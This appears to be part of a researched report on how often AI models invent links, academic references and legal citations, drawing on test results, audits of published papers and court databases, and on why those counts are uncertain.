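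A typical Gemini report therefore contained about 15 links that had apparently never existed, compared with one or two in an OpenAI report. The two agents together had a higher rate of such links than the models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%), but nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search, so the results do not show that deep research is always less reliable.

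Rao and colleagues describe their estimates of hallucinated links as lower bounds, but the estimates could also be too high. The archive does not contain every page that has existed, so a link to a real page that it never saved would count as hallucinated.

The team then gave three newer models a tool that tests links and let them replace the links that failed. On 435 questions, the share of links confirmed as broken fell sharply.

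| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true rates with the tool are probably somewhat higher. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked automatic visits. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. Counting these dead links would add about one or two percentage points to each model's rate.

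How well the tool works also depends on how well the model uses it. In an early trial, GPT-5-nano tested its links but often proposed the same broken ones again, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

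## Audits of references in published papers

Audits of published papers count the invented references that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submitted papers get past the moderators of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints with the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

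The second figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it understates how much editors catch. According to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

### The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University, which later ran the test of 26 models. The audit covered about 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) and HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) describe the method:

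1. The system kept only references with a PubMed number, which identifies a paper in the PubMed database. This left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references.
2. It looked up each number and compared the record with the reference.
3. Where the two did not match, it applied filters to remove harmless differences, such as a shortened title.
4. It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them had the title, the reference counted as fabricated. If one did, the reference counted as a real work with the wrong number.

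The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Of the affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references. The worst example was a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, but review articles have longer reference lists and so more chances for an error. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

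The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were probably real. That would leave about 3,700 fabrications. The team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about the method.

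### An estimate from four repositories

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that they could not match to any known work, and how much that share had risen since before the spread of language models. They did not try to label individual references as fabricated. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), and from a 10% random sample of PubMed Central.

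The team searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed items that did not seem to be academic works, and a second search with cleaned-up titles left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the team checked Google Scholar.

Some real references always fail such a search, so the team subtracted the earlier failure rate. In simplified form:

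estimated hallucinated share = share unmatched now − share unmatched before language models

If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.27% had none in 2025, the estimate would be the difference, 0.27%, but nobody could tell which references made up the excess.

The next table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Repository | Share of references | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
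| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

By assuming that the trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues arrived at 146,932 hallucinated references for the whole of 2025.

### Why the two audits disagree about biomedical papers

The *Lancet* audit found fabrications in about 0.004% of the references it checked. The estimate of 0.27% for papers from the same archive is about 65 times as high.

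The dates explain part of the gap. The 0.004% figure is an average over three years, and the rate was much lower at the start. At the end of 2025 the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked an average of 39 references per paper, so the rate was about 0.013% of references. The other estimate is still about 20 times as high.

The choice of references could explain most of the rest. A work that does not exist has no PubMed number, so an invented reference could enter the *Lancet* audit only if it carried another paper's number. A model may supply the wrong number along with the reference. One reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers' software often adds the wrong number later, when it tries to match references to PubMed.

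The audit did not cover the 23% of references without a number, where most invented references would probably be. If about 1.1% of those were invented, the overall rate would be 0.27%. Nobody has published a check of them, so both rates are guesses.

The methods also tend to err in opposite directions. The *Lancet* study's filters, meant to avoid false accusations, may have removed some real fabrications. But this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the system would have had to miss about 95% of fabrications to account for a 20-fold gap.

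Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if real references have become harder to match. For example, the databases may not yet include the newest works cited in a 2025 paper, but they have had years to add the works cited in 2020. The final search in Google Scholar should reduce this problem.

Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because they accept titles with small errors. They also accept a title that several papers have cited, even if they cannot find the work itself, so an invented reference that other authors copied could count as real.

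### Conferences and the *Nature* analysis

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited all 17,842 papers from three conferences on computational linguistics in 2024 and 2025. They extracted 741,656 references from the PDFs and focused on those that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own publications. Their program flagged references in 2,950 papers. They then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first invented one in each paper.

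Of the 2,950 papers, 295 contained an invented reference. The number rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and more than half of those 275 came from the year's last conference, EMNLP.

The program's flags alone would have been a poor measure of invented references. The share of papers with a flagged reference rose only from 14.3% to 18.1%, while the share with a confirmed invented reference rose about ninefold, from 0.28% to 2.59%. Invented references appeared in 5% of papers with a single flagged reference and 77% of those with four or more.

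For the *Nature* analysis, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells software for checking references. The software scored more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random in equal numbers from five large publishers. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand:

- 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist.
- 22 were false alarms, because the references pointed to real works.
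- 13 were unclear, for example because they cited regional journals in other languages.

If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Naddaf and Quill call this a rough estimate. The software flagged a few hundred more publications as possibly containing hallucinated references, but nobody checked those by hand, so the true rate in the sample may be higher. The sample also left out small publishers, which have fewer resources for checking references.

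Two smaller audits looked at other areas of computer science. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, hand checks confirmed that 30 of 464 suspect references were invented. At one conference, the number of confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

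| Audit | Publications | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics, 2025 | 2.6% |

The *Lancet* audit was the only one of the four to exclude references without a PubMed number, so the differences do not necessarily mean that computer scientists are less careful than doctors.

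### An audit that had to be corrected

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 surveys of research on language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the surveys. He withdrew the figure in the corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which appeared in November.

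The new audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. İlter also traced what happened to the 939 references that accounted for the original 17.0%.

| What the 939 "phantom" references were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| Real works with a wrong identifier, non-academic sources, or items the new audit could not fully check | 42 |
| References that needed a check by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
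| No matching reference in the survey | 208 |

So 731 of the 939 corresponded to a reference in one of the surveys, and none of those was a fabrication.

Most of the errors arose because the first audit read references from PDF files, where spaces and line breaks often disappear. When the space after a DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication) was missing, the program treated the text that followed as part of the code, so the lookup found nothing. This error affected 116 of the 154 references that the first audit marked as broken links, and another 33 had codes that were cut short. Missing spaces also prevented the program from matching titles. The 208 items with no matching reference seem to have been fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

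The first audit also missed all 13 actual fabrications. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 surveys, and three of those 16 contained nine of the fabrications. The other four were in a survey from which it did extract references, but it flagged none of them.

For the second audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, which avoids most of these errors. İlter also stopped counting a failed search as evidence that a work did not exist. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references with help from an AI model, but no second person independently checked the verdicts. The confidence interval for the rate, 0.08% to 0.25%, is probably too narrow because it treats the references as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two surveys.

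The correction casts more doubt on some of the other audits than on others. The *Lancet* team used structured text, so it did not have to extract references from PDFs. Sakai and colleagues used PDFs but checked the program's flags by hand and rejected most of them. Zhao and colleagues read some arXiv papers from PDFs, but subtracting the earlier failure rate would cancel extraction errors that stayed constant over time. İlter's first audit had neither a hand check nor a baseline.

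### Chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references. Such a reference combines plausible parts, some of them from real publications, into a description of a publication that does not exist. Naddaf and Quill quote another name for them, "Frankenstein" citations.

One survey cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with the correct arXiv identifier but an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the end of the title. Another survey cited REPE, a real system, but gave the wrong authors, title and conference. The DOI it gave was also wrong, though it began with the correct code for the conference's publisher.

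Each of the usual automatic checks can fail on references like these:

- **Looking up the identifier.** Two of the nine had the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so the lookup led to a real paper.
- **Searching for the title.** The first pass of İlter's new audit classed eight of all 13 fabrications as partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. A program could easily treat them as minor errors.
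- **Comparing the authors.** This check flagged 67 references for having a familiar title but different authors, and only two were chimeric. In five other cases the title had changed so much that the search no longer found the real work to compare.

The line between a chimeric reference and a real one with mistakes is partly a matter of judgement. The identifier in the Self-Refine reference leads to the right paper, yet İlter counts the reference as fabricated. İlter counts four other references, which had an altered title or author name, as real works with errors. Counting these four as fabricated would raise the rate from 0.14% to 0.19%.

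Ready-made checking tools also produce many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, of which 33 were fabricated or had other faults. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 faulty ones.

### How much of the rise comes from language models

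The timing of the rise in invented references is consistent with language models being a cause. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Topaz's group and Zhao's group both found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024. That is later than the publishing delay alone would suggest, and Zhao's group thinks the reason may be that people only later began commonly using models to find references.

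Zhao and colleagues also estimated the use of language models from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Fields with more signs of AI writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. These correlations cannot show that a model produced any particular reference. An author short of time might use a model to write and also neglect to check references that came from somewhere else.

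In a few cases the origin of a false reference is known. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental paper that cited a distorted version of one of his preprints, and one of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference. In a Chinese-language interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz said that a chatbot had inserted a false reference into a commentary he was editing. He missed it despite checking, but the journal's editor noticed it.

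Paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers, are another possible source. The *Lancet* audit found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal with the same two core authors. Together they contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabrications were concentrated in large open-access publishers, where others have found paper mills active. But he also thought that in many papers with one or two fabricated references, the authors had made an honest mistake by not checking a model's output.

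The distribution of the fabrications across papers gives some support to that view. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the increase came mainly from papers in which up to 10% of references had no match. On arXiv, the share of such papers rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 0.1 points. The rise was therefore probably not caused by a small number of almost entirely fake papers. Paper mills remain a possible cause, because they can also produce papers with mostly real references. They may use language models too, so the two explanations overlap.

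Some invented references are older than ChatGPT. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one that appeared in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates entries for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can get a genuine-looking record. Sakai and colleagues found such an entry for a nonexistent 2024 conference paper, which at least two papers had cited. An author can therefore copy an invented reference without using a model, even if a model originally produced it.

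Tay reports that 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for the GhostCite study said they pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Carelessness helps to explain why invented references survive, but it is a poor explanation for a tenfold rise in about three years, unless authors and editors suddenly became far less careful. A more likely cause is a larger supply of plausible invented references, and language models are the most obvious source.

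None of the audits can determine how much of the rise is due to models, paper mills or human error. The form of a reference is only weak evidence of its origin. İlter found the same invented co-authors in different references, as well as generic pairs of names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". These patterns make independent human errors less likely but do not prove that a model was responsible. Asking a model to fill the same gap again also helps little, because the models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely reproduced the published fabrication.

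## Court records of invented authorities

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel ruled on sanctions on 22 June 2023 and attached a copy of one invented decision, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis added the full text of the fake case to their databases, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days. Willison (2025) recalls assuming that the publicity would help stop other lawyers from making the same mistake.

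### How the main database works

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, realised how little data there was on language model hallucinations in court. He began collecting decisions from around the world in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

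Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not normally enough, although he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He uses four main labels, and a decision can have several.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The source does not exist. | A lawyer in Canada relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". |
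| False quotes | The source is real but the quotation is not. | Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations. |
| Misrepresented | The source is real but does not support the claim. | A New York court publicly censured a lawyer who had misrepresented three cases. |
| Outdated advice | The law has been repealed or overturned. | A lawyer in Colorado relied on a repealed law, as well as four fabricated cases. |

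Demir reports that in October 2026, 933 of the database's 2,203 entries (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it did not support.

The evidence that AI caused an error is often indirect. The database lists the AI tool as "Implied" for 39 of 50 decisions from 4 to 18 November 2025, as "Unidentified" for nine and as ChatGPT for two.

One of the 39 is *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, in which the insurer's lawyers filed a document with wrong case names, dates and courts. They blamed typing errors and poor eyesight, which the judge called "simply not credible". The court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors, but the case is still in the database.

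### Growth of the database

The database held 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The oldest was *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. It was decided eight days before *Mata*. By late December the database held 712 cases, about 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total reached 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and Robert puts it at 2,334 on 23 November.

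A running total falls only if Charlotin removes entries, so it obscures any slowdown. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 show a decline.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but test results are mixed. In the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 hallucinated far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 but more than a 2024 model.

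Some or all of the decline could also be due to delays in finding decisions. Demir reports 2,203 cases, 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. But the database had only 712 cases in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the earlier decisions after the year ended. If he finds about 200 more decisions from July to November 2026, the daily rate for those months will match the second quarter's.

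### Which lawyers appear in the records

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to study lawyers in the United States. She downloaded it on 9 October 2025, removed cases in which people represented themselves, and read the court orders in the remaining 114 cases. In each one, the court or the opposing lawyers had suspected or shown that AI caused errors in a lawyer's filing.

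The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant in 35 (31%). The other 15 did not fit either category or came from areas such as bankruptcy and family law. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the figures for firm size add up to 129.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
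| Government | 2 | 2% |

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small or solo practice using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. This describes the sample, but it does not show that lawyers in small firms are more likely to make these errors. If small firms filed 90% of the documents lawyers prepared with AI, they would account for about 90% of the cases even with the same error rate as large firms. Large firms may also have more staff to check their opponents' citations, which would make errors by small firms more likely to be discovered.

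The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker still, because only 34 of the 114 cases identified a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34 and Westlaw's tools in six. These counts don't show which product is more reliable, because the number of lawyers using each one is unknown.

The cases are not all independent, either. Five lawyers appeared in more than one, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days.

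Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases involving people who represented themselves, more than the number involving lawyers. The proportions were similar in June 2026, when UNC Law Library reported that about 60% of the database's US cases involved self-represented people and about 40% involved lawyers.

### British cases

Matthew Lee, a barrister in London, keeps a separate list of UK cases. He knew of only two or three in February 2025. The list had 76 entries on 3 September 2026, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 by 28 October.

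In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Lee warns that the entries include suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones. Some entries concern false citations that may not involve AI, and the number of entries may differ from the number of separate judgments.

By Lee's provisional count, 64% of the entries involve people or companies that represented themselves, including lawyers. Another 18% involve lawyers or law firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The Employment Tribunal, the First-tier Tribunal and the Upper Tribunal together account for 61% of the entries. Lee says these figures cannot be used to compare how often different groups make errors.

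A search limited to England and Wales found far fewer cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 in published judgments from 2026. The Bureau also looked for problems other than false citations. In one case, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement, with instructions to make it as moving as possible.

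### A false case in a decision to prosecute

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*.

The boy's lawyers were already challenging the prosecution in the High Court when the CPS gave them the record in October. After they discovered the false citation, the prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009, *R v JTB*. The lawyers replied that the principles she had attributed to the case did not appear in that decision either.

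The judges ruled on 29 October. They called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*) but found that the error did not affect the outcome, because some of the principles were uncontroversial and they rejected the criticisms of the others.

The court made no finding about where the citation came from, and its judgment does not mention AI. The CPS confirmed only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), *The Guardian* understood that the false case appeared in an AI summary of the prosecutor's internet search results. AI is therefore the likely source.

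If *The Guardian*'s account is right, a person can pick up an invented case from an AI summary on a search page, without deciding to use a chatbot. The High Court had already said in June 2025, in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, that lawyers must check research done with AI, just as they are responsible for information from an internet search.

The false citation was in an internal record that the boy's lawyers received only because they had challenged the decision in court. The judgment alone contains no direct evidence that AI was involved, so a database built from judgments could easily miss the case or list it only as suspected.

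### What the counts cannot show

The number of reported cases depends on three things:

reported cases = filings made with AI × share that contain an invented authority × share of those that a court detects and writes up

Only the number on the left is roughly known. No court counts the filings prepared with AI, so the records cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The next table uses hypothetical numbers to show how reported cases and the error rate can move in different directions.

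| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings made with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented authority | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Filings with an invented authority | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of those that courts write up | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Reported cases | 50 | 400 | 200 |

Between the first and second years, reported cases rise eightfold because ten times as many people use AI and courts write up twice the share of errors. The error rate falls by more than half over the same period. In the third year, reported cases fall by half because courts write up a smaller share of errors, although the filings are no more accurate.

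Several changes have probably made detection more likely. Charlotin has built an automated citation checker, and lawyers now know to look for invented cases. They also have a financial reason to look, since courts have ordered the side that filed the errors to pay opponents for the time spent exposing them. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found false citations in their filing.

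Detection still depends on who the opposing party is. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case, a lawyer cited three invented cases against an opponent who had no lawyer. The judge noted that nobody on the other side could point out the false citations, and the court had to investigate them itself.

Judges may also notice an error and not mention it, or deal with it in a hearing that produces no published decision. Lee told *The Guardian* that the known British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower courts' decisions are never published. UNC Law Library says that records in the United States likewise include only people who were caught by a court that reported it.

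Even the number of published decisions is uncertain. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had flagged unverifiable citations in 889 decisions and Westlaw had done the same in 797. About two thirds of Charlotin's US cases came from federal courts, although state courts handle far more lawsuits. Federal decisions are easier to find, which could explain much of the difference. Robert notes that the database also covers the United States better than other countries because US court records are more accessible.

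The missing denominator helps explain why experts disagree about the size of the problem. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that the problem was "metastasizing" and becoming a widespread nuisance for the courts. Charlotin told Robert almost a year later that there were not that many cases, "all things considered". Both views are compatible with different error rates, because a few thousand cases worldwide is small compared with the number of lawsuits, but each one can take up a judge's time and harm a client.

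After a Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) lawyer cited invented cases to the High Court in an extradition appeal, managers reviewed 78 of the lawyer's other cases. They found no similar errors, according to Legal Futures. Such checks of filings that had not already raised concerns are rare. A review of one lawyer's work cannot give a rate for the whole CPS, but a similar check of a random sample of court filings could show how often they contain invented authorities.
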